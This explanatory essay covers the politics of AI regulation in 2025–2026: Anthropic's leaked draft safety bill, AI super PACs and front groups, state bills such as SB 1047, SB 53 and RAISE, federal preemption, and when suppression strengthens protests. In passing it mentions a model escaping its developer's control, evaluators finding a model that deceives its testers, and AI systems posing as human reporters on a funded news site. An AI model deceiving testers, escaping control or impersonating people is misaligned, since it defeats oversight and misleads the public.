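On October 16, 2026, *Politico* published a draft law that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of doing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

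Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the labs and their models. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The labs could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition would bar a lab from paying more for a favorable result, but the lab could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year, and the evaluators would know this.

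California's SB 53 also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but to define the risks that a company has to assess and report. Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may act, and the word "imminent" limits it further. Evaluators who find that a model deceives its testers and is getting better at it may have good reason to be alarmed, but be unable to say that it will kill 50 people soon. Wynd Kaufmyn's lawyers had a similar problem when they tried to present extinction as an emergency.

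Safety advocates reacted badly, some of them "viscerally angry", as Stanciuc (2026) put it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. They had expected better from the lab with the strongest reputation for caution, which, according to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, now found itself on the defensive. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made the fullest case against the draft:

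- It is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that was already before Congress.
- It arguably makes it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today.
- Congress is unusually willing to act on AI, and passing a weak law now could use up that willingness.

The first claim seems right, at least on the power to block models. Stanciuc reports that under the draft, officials would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and evaluators wouldn't even need a license. The second claim is less certain because the government's existing powers over AI models are unclear, but it could well be true in practice. Once a law sets out when officials may block a model, a company can argue in court that they may not block it in any other circumstances.

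The third claim is an accusation of forestalling, and the model helps to explain why a weak law might forestall stricter rules better than a promise. Activists discount a company's policy because the company can rewrite it, and they would discount a law much less. A law also covers every lab, and Malhotra and colleagues found that support for stricter rules dropped most under that condition. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, so activists could lose protections they already have.

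Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own. It described the contents as "sensible policies" that it had advocated openly since publishing its Advanced AI Framework in June. It conceded that the part about state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. That change would address one complaint but would not lower the high bar for blocking a model.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same summer, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. This suggests a better defense than the one the company gave: if Congress is that slow and AI is moving that fast, a weak law this year could prevent more harm than a strong one in three years. Suppose a strong bill is worth 10 but has a 20% chance of passing in time, and a weak one is worth 4 with a 70% chance. The weak bill is then the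 better choice, with an expected value of 2.8 against 2. If the strong bill's chance is 40%, its expected value rises to 4 and it becomes the better choice. Most of the disagreement between Anthropic and its critics is about that probability, and about whether Congress would strengthen a weak law later. Congress rarely returns quickly to a subject it thinks it has dealt with, which favors the critics.

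### The November proposals and "regulatory capture"

A month later, Amodei (2026) asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. The government would be able to block risky training, not just the release of a finished model. After building a much stronger model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

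The waiting period comes closest to what protesters have asked for. Protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, and the waiting period would interrupt it for two or three months at a time. It wouldn't meet PauseAI's main demand, but if Congress passed it, it would be a real gain for groups that want enforceable rules on the labs.

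The backlash in October may have pushed Amodei toward stronger proposals. They may also have been in preparation already, or they may sound tougher only because an essay of principles always sounds tougher than a draft written to attract votes. The essay also lists steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. These burden the company whether or not Congress acts, so they are better evidence of sincerity than a proposal is. Industry-wide promises are so effective at forestalling regulation because they cover the whole industry, so steps by one lab are unlikely to do much to reduce the demand for a law.

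The proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to the *National Review*'s summary of Terry (2026), *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. *Axios* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, often by making it harder for new companies to compete. Anthropic could easily afford a $10 million audit that could bankrupt a startup. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies in other industries have used safety rules this way.

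Regulatory capture explains some parts of the plan better than others. Amodei's rules are for frontier labs, so they would never affect most startups, though they might affect a well-funded company trying to catch up. The waiting period would first affect whichever lab had the strongest model, which in late 2026 was often Anthropic. A company designing rules purely to protect its lead would probably have left it out. Outside testing and evaluators are easier to explain as capture, since a company that already does much of this work would have to change little to comply.

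Sacks and the safety advocates made nearly opposite complaints. Sacks thought Anthropic wanted rules too heavy for its rivals, while Hashim had thought its draft was too light to stop anyone. A law could in principle do both, by burdening newcomers with paperwork while almost never letting officials block a model. The October draft was closer to this than the November plan.

Anthropic's earlier conduct doesn't show which of the two it will fight for. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to soften SB 1047, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill. The following year, Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53. If the FRONTIER Act comes to a vote, Anthropic will have to support it, stay neutral or press for something closer to its own draft. Its lobbying then will be better evidence of its position than the essays.

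## Election money, front groups and the fight over state AI laws

Counter-mobilization means organizing money, voters or groups against a movement and its allies. A company that can't satisfy its critics can try this instead. Unlike forestalling, it doesn't require the company to concede anything. It leaves activists free to speak, but the legislators they were counting on may lose their seats or become more cautious. Both sides of AI politics have used counter-mobilization since 2025. By the midterm elections of November 2026, the groups that wanted stricter rules were spending more on candidates than the groups that wanted lighter ones.

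### How to recognize a front group

In open lobbying, a company argues for its interests under its own name, as OpenAI did in August 2024 when it wrote to the sponsor of California's SB 1047 to oppose the bill. A company can also fund an ally, a separate organization that has its own leaders and views and discloses its funding sources. A front group presents itself as independent or grassroots, but an interested party funds or directs it.

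The sociologist Edward Walker studied American consulting firms that recruit citizens to write letters, call legislators and attend hearings on a client's behalf. In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), he argued that these firms mostly look for people who already agree with the client and are likely to act, rather than inventing supporters. This tends to amplify people who were already politically active. Walker therefore reserves the word "astroturf", or fake grassroots, for campaigns that pay people to take part, fabricate support or hide their sponsor.

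A group can have real members and still be a front. In 1993 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller set up the National Smokers Alliance with money from Philip Morris. Many of its members were smokers who sincerely disliked smoking bans, but the tobacco company funded the organization that spoke for them.

To identify a front group, it helps to ask who pays for it, who makes its decisions, and what it discloses about both. One bad answer isn't enough to show that a group is a front, because a group can take a company's money and still criticize the company, and a small group may keep its donors private to protect them. OpenAI asked much the same questions when it subpoenaed its critics.

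### Leading the Future and its Delaware companies

Leading the Future is the largest super PAC network supporting the AI industry. When it launched in August 2025, it had gathered $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favored stricter regulation, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025). Its main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network's parent organization passes money to American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats.

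Anyone can find these donors in public filings, so the network does fairly well on the first question. The second is harder to answer. OpenAI has said it doesn't direct the network or see into its operations. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found it. Both statements could be true, since executives can help found a network that their company doesn't run.

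Voters who see only the ads learn much less. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the outlet Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one ad that praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither mentioned AI. The rival network, Public First, also funded ads that didn't mention AI, for a Republican and a Democrat in Texas.

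In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that the network's super PACs Think Big and American Mission were hiding whom they paid. Think Big had sent 96.8% of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission about 94% to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website or any other federal client. American Mission had paid Summit Ridge for everything from television ads to banking fees.

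A super PAC may legally pay an agency that hires subcontractors, and it usually doesn't have to list the subcontractors. The complaint depends on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge are real agencies or only conduits. The matching dates and missing websites make it more plausible that they are conduits, but don't prove it. Leading the Future has said its methods are legal. By late October, Think Big had paid Lantern $21.3 million and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $17.4 million, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. The FEC lacked the quorum to rule on the complaint.

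If the allegation is right, the Delaware companies conceal who received the money, which stops outsiders from checking who made the ads or whether the same consultants worked for candidates of both parties. The companies don't conceal who gave the money, so using them doesn't make either super PAC a front group.

A fake activist fits the definition of a front much better. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that Leading the Future had been running false accounts on Twitter, including one that posed as an anti-AI activist and posted violent rhetoric. The network's nonprofit arm admitted to the accounts but called them "parody meme accounts run by an outside vendor". Parody normally depends on the audience recognizing it, and readers who took the account for a real activist would not have known who paid for it or decided what it posted. The report came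 out about two months after the firebombing at Sam Altman's house, when real activists were trying hard to show that they rejected violence.

QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* also alleges that the network funded a news site where AI systems posed as human reporters, and that it paid TikTok influencers to spread fear of Chinese AI. QuitGPT isn't a neutral source, because it is campaigning to get politicians to refuse the network's money, but *WIRED* independently reported the influencer campaign and traced it to the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI. As a nonprofit, it doesn't have to name its donors.

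The same gap exists on the other side. Public First Action, a nonprofit led by the former representatives Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, has received $40 million from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that nobody could spend the money on elections. Public First Action nevertheless passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. Other donors may have supplied all of it, but the nonprofit doesn't have to name them. Even if it kept to the condition, Anthropic's gift could have freed other donors' money for elections by paying for the group's other work. Public First Action looks like a funded ally and not a front, because its largest known backer announced its gifts publicly, but outsiders can't check how separate the election money was.

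### What happened to three state bills

Before the super PACs existed, the fight was over bills in state legislatures. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill despite opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, as well as Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress.

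Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law about the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people used a model. Safety researchers had debated the first point themselves. But Newsom also had to consider an industry based largely in California and a party whose leaders were publicly divided. We can't tell from his veto message how much each of these influenced him.

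Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend an approach, and Wiener based SB 53 partly on their work. Newsom signed the bill a year after the veto. The new law relies on transparency and leaves out most of what the industry had disliked in SB 1047, including the requirements for outside audits and a shutdown capability.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly, and Senator Andrew Gounardes got it through the legislature in June 2025. Their version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the sponsors agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The final law still requires developers to report serious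 incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and creates an oversight office.

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November, while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the bill. Leicht predicted in *The Night Before Preemption* that this would help the bill, because a veto would look like giving in to big technology companies. Hochul signed it, but the law was much weaker. The threat of election spending may have contributed to the changes, but ordinary lobbying may have too, or Hochul may have wanted to match a law that the companies already had to follow.

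### Why the level of government matters

Activists usually campaign where they are strongest, and an opponent who is losing there can try to move the decision to another level of government. In the 1980s and 1990s, tobacco companies asked states to stop cities from passing their own smoking bans. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, said in 1995 that the industry couldn't win locally, where health campaigners were strongest, so its priority was to move the question to the federal level, or at least to the states.

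Leaving AI law to Congress alone can reduce activists' chances of success without anyone answering their arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict AI safety bill has a 5% chance of passing in any one state, and activists try in 20 states. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one bill passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One success in a large state may be enough, because a lab is unlikely to train a separate model for California. If only Congress can act, and a bill there has a 10% chance, the activists' chance of success falls from 64% to 10%.

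State results aren't really independent, since legislators copy each other and the same companies lobby everywhere. A victory in Congress would also be worth more than one in a single state. But if the fight moved to Congress, activists would lose much of what they had built, including their contacts in state capitols and their knowledge of how each one works. A federal bill also has to get through committees in both chambers, usually win 60 votes in the Senate and survive a possible veto.

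### The attempts at federal preemption

Federal preemption, a national law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules, would move AI policy from the states to the federal government. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps most policy provisions out of budget bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee turned the moratorium into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #58*, this weakened the moratorium, because the Senate's parliamentarian allowed the condition to apply only to $500 million in new funds and not to the $42.45 billion that Congress had already provided. States might have chosen to give up the new money and regulate AI anyway.

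Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then worked out a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on internet safety. Blackburn dropped it after Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and others reportedly reached out to her. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, moved to delete the moratorium, and on July 1 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz himself voted for deletion once he knew he had lost, and other supporters may have done the same. Still, right-wing populists, child safety groups, unions and AI safety advocates had all opposed the proposal, though they agreed on little else.

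Preemption was back within months. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill, and someone leaked a draft executive order. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports a poll in which 57% of voters opposed putting preemption in the defense bill and 19% supported it. Leading the Future committed $10 million to a three-week campaign for preemption. Leicht thought the draft order was mainly meant to push Congress to act.

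Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, and that December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't cancel a state law on its own. This one works more like channeling, because a governor who signs a strict bill now has to consider the risk of a federal lawsuit and lost funds. The order didn't stop Hochul from signing the revised RAISE Act about a week later, though it may have made a milder law more attractive.

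In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but they could still regulate how people used the models. In return, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get legal authority and $100 million a year. The center would license outside auditors to check both whether a lab had followed its own plan and whether its precautions were adequate. Trahan's office told Transformer that the final bill would force companies to do what the auditors considered necessary.

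Many safety groups rejected the draft anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran ads against Trahan. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too. By October, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act was before Congress, along with Anthropic's leaked draft, which would also have overridden some state laws.

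Congress had passed no preemption law by the November election. Democrats won control of both chambers (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so a standalone ban on state AI rules has little chance in the Congress that meets in January 2027. But Trump can still veto whatever that Congress passes. If preemption becomes law before 2029, it will probably be part of a trade like the one Trahan and Obernolte proposed. Meanwhile, states have kept legislating, and in 2026 Illinois passed a bill requiring audits of frontier labs.

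### The case for one national rule

Companies argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow American developers down and help China, as Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports. This argument serves their interests, but there are good reasons for a national rule that don't depend on the companies' motives:

- A model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers every state, whichever one its developer is based in.
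- If California's law sets the standard for the whole country, most Americans can't vote for or against the people who wrote it.
- The federal government has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that a state agency would struggle to get.
- A large lab can afford a compliance team for each state, but a small competitor may not be able to.

Leicht also argues that a deal on preemption may be the quickest way to get a competent federal regulator. This is much like the argument for passing Anthropic's weaker bill now.

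The opponents' best reply is that states have passed several AI safety laws, while Congress has passed none of comparable scope. Freezing state law in exchange for a future federal standard would remove existing protections if the standard never came. The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, since New York changed its law to resemble California's. The complaint is stronger for companies that use AI in hiring or lending, because the rules they face vary more.

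Whether federal preemption neutralizes activists depends largely on what replaces the state laws. A bill that offered nothing in return would be a clear case of neutralization if it worked, because it would close off the states, where activists had been winning. If the bill also required audits, activists could end up with more than the states had given them. Transformer's main reservations about the Obernolte-Trahan draft were that its ban might cover some child safety laws without an adequate federal replacement, and that states could no longer tighten their own frontier AI rules.

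### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Four main networks spent money on AI in the midterms. Gage sorts them by their funders and aims:

| Network | Main sources of money | Aim | Competitive general election races |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation under one national law | Lost the three it chose to contest |
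| **Public First** | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier labs | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| **Guardrails Alliance** | AI industry employees and two unions of teachers and professors | Make the AI industry's political money a liability | All five of its targets lost |
| **Tomorrow Together** | Democratic donors | Make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry | All six of its targets lost |

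Published totals for this spending range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they measure different things:

- The $250 million in White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, combines AI with the cryptocurrency industry, which spent about $170 million of it.
- The Campaign Legal Center's report *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million, but the groups they gave to didn't spend all of it on candidates.
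- White's own tracker, as Stan cites it, shows $79 million in spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats.
- Gage's figure, from the tracker run by the publication Transformer, is $72.3 million. The two trackers probably include slightly different groups.
- Sledge's $50.7 million covers only two networks and only the primaries.

Either $72 million or $79 million is therefore a reasonable figure for AI groups' spending on congressional candidates. Neither figure includes nonprofit ads that avoid telling people how to vote, or spending on state elections, for which Meta set up separate super PACs in 2025.

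Leading the Future's own funding is less certain. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million from each of the firm's two founders and $25 million from the Brockmans, for a total of $125 million. Gage lists the founders and the Brockmans but no separate gift from the firm, for a total of $75 million. Election rules can attribute a partnership's gift to both the partnership and its owners, so the larger total may count the same $50 million twice. The smaller total fits the network's accounts better, since the parent organization had paid out about $52 million shortly before the election and the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

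By Gage's count, the industry's side spent $27.9 million on candidates, while the groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Some of the difference arose because Leading the Future lost support among its own donors. Brockman withdrew a further gift of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested, and an adviser to the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving at all. The network reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

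### The race for New York's 12th District

Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Together, the two largest networks spent more than two-fifths of their primary money on his Democratic primary in June 2026. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent for and against him. (Think Big's payments to its Delaware company happened to total the same amount.) *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, which adds up to about $23 million. The difference may come from rounding, or from how each count treats allied groups.

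Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. Lasher had been the favorite from the start, and Bores's supporters had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. Money therefore probably didn't decide the race, and the result is weak evidence that Leading the Future can end the campaign of someone who wrote an AI safety law.

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and in the fall he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The industry's network spent $8 million, and the district still chose someone who wanted strict rules. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The national coverage of the race supports his claim, although as a defeated candidate he had reason to look for something positive in the result.

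### The general election

After the primary, the industry's network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on seats where its candidate was almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how backing safe candidates inflates a group's record. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied, reported backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. It had won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half its money had gone to losing candidates.

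Backing likely winners can still be useful, because a new member of Congress may remember who helped. But it's hard to see what policy some of the spending was meant to advance. Leading the Future spent $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. It also funded a Florida group that backed Byron Donalds for governor, and Donalds then said he disagreed with Trump about overriding state AI laws.

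The network lost all three of the competitive races it chose. It spent the most, $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Aaron Flint lost in Montana, and Laurie Buckhout lost in North Carolina, where her opponents had run an ad attacking her over the AI super PACs' support.

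Candidates who wanted stricter rules did better, and some of their backers claimed credit. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed ten candidates between them, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both targeted, and all ten lost. Nearly all were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. A group that opposes vulnerable Republicans in such a year will have an excellent record even if its ads change nobody's vote.

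Public First is a better test because it supported candidates from both parties on the same issue. Four of its Democrats won, including Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who took Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco. Four of its Republicans lost, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the main exception. Leading the Future's three losing candidates were also Republicans, while Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it supported in Florida, won. Anyone who knew the candidates' parties could have predicted almost all of these results, whichever side of the AI industry had paid for the ads.

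The most interesting exception is Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, a Democrat whose defeat the national swing doesn't explain. Guardrails Alliance had spent against him, but he had also had close races before the group existed. Researchers could learn more by comparing each targeted candidate's result with those of similar candidates whom nobody had targeted. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the money changed the outcome of a few close races or none.

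The issue seems to have mattered more than the groups' spending. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their decision. Local ballot measures on data centers also went overwhelmingly against the industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races in which Democrats and their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and wants Democrats to keep running on the issue. Its argument that campaigns test a message before paying to broadcast it is still fairly convincing. But many of these ads were about electricity bills or the industry's closeness to Trump, so they are weak evidence of whether voters want a pause in AI development.

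### Did the threat of spending change anything?

A super PAC can influence legislators without winning elections. If a state senator drops a bill for fear that its sponsor could be targeted as Alex Bores was, the super PAC has blocked the bill before anyone votes, at no extra cost to its donors. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress comes from this kind of fear.

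Writing a safety law brought Bores $8 million in attack ads, but also national fame and about $15 million in support, so his example can either deter other legislators or encourage them. Public First's spending therefore had a purpose even where it didn't win seats, because legislators could see that they wouldn't face the industry alone. Leicht expected this in 2025 and thought the two networks might largely cancel each other out.

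Leicht described a different effect in *The Flood*, written in July 2026 after the New York primary. He wrote that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on AI, and that some candidates were refusing to discuss it, because any statement could turn their race into a fight between two rich networks. He also blamed the safety side, whose ads against Trahan may have scared off legislators interested in a compromise. This is one commentator's account, and he had liked Trahan's draft. But if he is right, the two sides have together made politicians avoid the subject, which mainly helps those who benefit from having no law.

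There is only limited public evidence that legislators were scared off. After Leading the Future launched, New York enacted the RAISE Act, Illinois passed its audit bill and California adopted two more AI safety laws. In Washington, members of both parties sponsored restrictions on AI, and by the fall senators were negotiating a safety bill. The spending didn't stop legislators from introducing these bills, but it may have weakened some of them, and the changes to the RAISE Act are the most likely example.

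The AI industry may also find it harder now to threaten candidates with its money. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in three states, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll, and few voters know who funds the ads they see, so the real effect is probably much smaller.

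Election spending can also reach officials who enforce the law. Baker (2026), in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*, reported in September that a new political group linked to the AI industry was buying ads in the Democratic primary for attorney general. Delaware's attorney general is one of the two officials who set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. A few million dollars, a small amount in a national campaign, could be the largest sum anyone spends in a small state's primary.

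Leading the Future says it is committed to several election cycles and is looking ahead to 2028. The new Congress will provide an earlier and better test of whether the group's spending deters lawmakers. If members who face difficult primaries sponsor AI bills about as often as members with safe seats, the threat probably isn't working. If they avoid the subject, the $8 million spent against Bores may have had more effect than the result in New York suggests.

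## When suppression strengthens a protest

Activists often claim that an attempt to suppress them made them stronger, as Greenpeace did after the Dakota Access lawsuit and Alex Bores did after his defeat in New York. If they are right, the attempt backfired, meaning it increased support for the protest or participation in it.

Evidence that suppression backfired would be more donations, recruits, votes or public support than the group would otherwise have had. Publicity alone isn't enough, because an arrest can put a group in the news for a week without bringing in volunteers or changing anyone's mind. Backfire is as hard to judge as neutralization, because both require estimating what would have happened without the suppression.

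### The two conditions

In 1930, followers of Mohandas Gandhi walked in columns toward the Dharasana saltworks to protest Britain's monopoly on salt in India. Police under British command beat them to the ground with steel-tipped clubs, and the marchers didn't raise their arms to protect themselves. Their restraint apparently didn't win over the police, some of whom became angrier and hit harder. But support for Indian independence grew among people who heard about the beatings. The American writer Richard Gregg thought such restraint would win over attackers, and called that effect "moral jiu-jitsu". Gene Sharp, who pioneered research on nonviolent action, later called the wider effect on public support "political jiu-jitsu".

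Hess and Martin (2006), in *Repression, backfire, and the theory of transformative events*, argue that an act of repression backfires only if people see it as unjust and news of it reaches enough of them that the authorities can't ignore their anger. Los Angeles police had beaten other people more severely than they beat Rodney King in 1991, but a bystander filmed King's beating and television stations broadcast it.

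Nonviolent suppression can also backfire. In 1972, American authorities arrested John Richardson, a doctor who was treating cancer patients with a natural substance called laetrile. Hess and Martin credit the arrest with greatly expanding the US movement for alternative cancer therapies. Laetrile doesn't cure cancer, so a movement can benefit from backfire even when its claims are wrong.

### How authorities limit outrage

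Most repression doesn't backfire. Martin (2026), in *When repression backfires*, attributes this to five methods that authorities use to limit outrage. Indonesian officials used all five after November 12, 1991, when their troops fired on a funeral procession that had become an independence protest in Dili, the capital of occupied East Timor:

- **Concealment:** They tried to keep evidence of the killings from leaving East Timor.
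- **Devaluing the victim:** Some leading officials made derogatory comments about the East Timorese.
- **Reinterpretation:** They reported 19 deaths, later 50, and said the marchers had started the violence. An independent commission estimated that 271 people had died.
- **Official procedures:** The government and the army each held an inquiry, and a few people served minimal prison terms.
- **Intimidation:** Troops assaulted and imprisoned supporters of independence.

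The methods failed in Dili because Western journalists saw the shooting and were able to leave and report it. Earlier massacres in East Timor had attracted little foreign attention because the only witnesses were survivors with no connections abroad. After the Dili shooting, foreign support for the East Timorese grew enormously. East Timor became independent in 2002, though independence also required the fall of Indonesia's ruler and a referendum.

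Martin thinks official procedures are the hardest of the five methods for activists to counter. Many people trust courts and inquiries to put things right, and the proceedings take so long that public anger often fades before they finish. He also lists rewards alongside intimidation, and notes that governments sometimes offer nonprofits money or a seat on a committee with little power, which amounts to co-optation.

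The five methods have a weakness as a theory because they assume an injustice took place. An official who denies wrongdoing is "reinterpreting" the event, even if the denial is true. If no outrage follows, one can always say the methods worked. A 2016 outline of the theory from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict adds that an injustice can harm perpetrators in the long term even when they seem to get away with it. It is hard to think of an outcome that would refute these claims. The two conditions are more useful because researchers can measure how many people heard about an act and ask them whether they thought it was fair.

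Hess and Martin also chose their main cases because repression had backfired in them. They did this to generate hypotheses, but cases chosen this way can't show how often repression backfires.

### Violence against unarmed protesters

*Explaining political jiu-jitsu* (Sutton, Butcher and Svensson, 2014) provides better evidence on when suppression strengthens a protest. It combined global records of governments using extreme violence against unarmed protests between 1989 and 2011 with a data set on protest campaigns. Violent repression was more likely to increase protest within the country, and to make members of the security forces defect, if an organized campaign already existed, but this made no difference to the reaction abroad. Among established campaigns, those with their own media, whether newspapers and radio or the internet, were more likely to see both more protest at home and repercussions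 abroad.

This fits the condition that people must learn of the act. It also suggests that turning outrage into participation takes an organization, since angry people have to know where to go. However, Sutton and colleagues warn of a selection effect in the campaign data. A list of established campaigns will miss protests that a massacre ended before they could grow into campaigns, so it will make backfire look more common than it is.

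The US civil rights movement planned for suppression to backfire. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) describes how its leaders chose Birmingham and Selma in Alabama partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers in front of cameras. In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By mid-1963, after police in Birmingham had turned dogs and fire hoses on marchers, 48% did. The figure then fell almost as quickly as it rose, but Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964.

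Wasow estimated how Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 affected presidential votes. He compared counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the two years before an election with similar counties that didn't. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, while violent protests lowered it.

To check that the violence was the cause, Wasow used the weather in the week after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. Rain keeps people indoors and has nothing to do with a county's politics, so comparing rainy and dry counties is a fairly good natural experiment. He estimated that the violent protests that month moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, depending on the method. Rainfall just before the assassination, or later that month when there were few protests, did not have this relationship with the vote.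 Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without that April's 137 violent protests, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

These estimates are stronger evidence about protesters' tactics than about repression, because they don't compare protests that police attacked with protests that police left alone. Wasow's evidence on repression comes from news coverage. When police or vigilantes attacked peaceful protesters, newspapers covered the protest more and focused on rights. When protesters used violence, newspapers focused on riots and disorder, regardless of how the police behaved. In Albany, Georgia, the police chief restrained his officers. After some protesters threw bricks and bottles at them, the *New York Times* reported on "2,000 angry Negroes", and King called off further protests.

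The 1960s may also be a poor guide to the present. The political scientist Ryan Enos, quoted by the writer Daniela Blei, points out that that decade's riots happened when racial tension was near its peak for the century, and that they caused far more destruction than recent ones. Enos and two colleagues found that a riot in Los Angeles made some voters more liberal on school funding, the opposite of what Wasow found for 1968.

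### Climate protest

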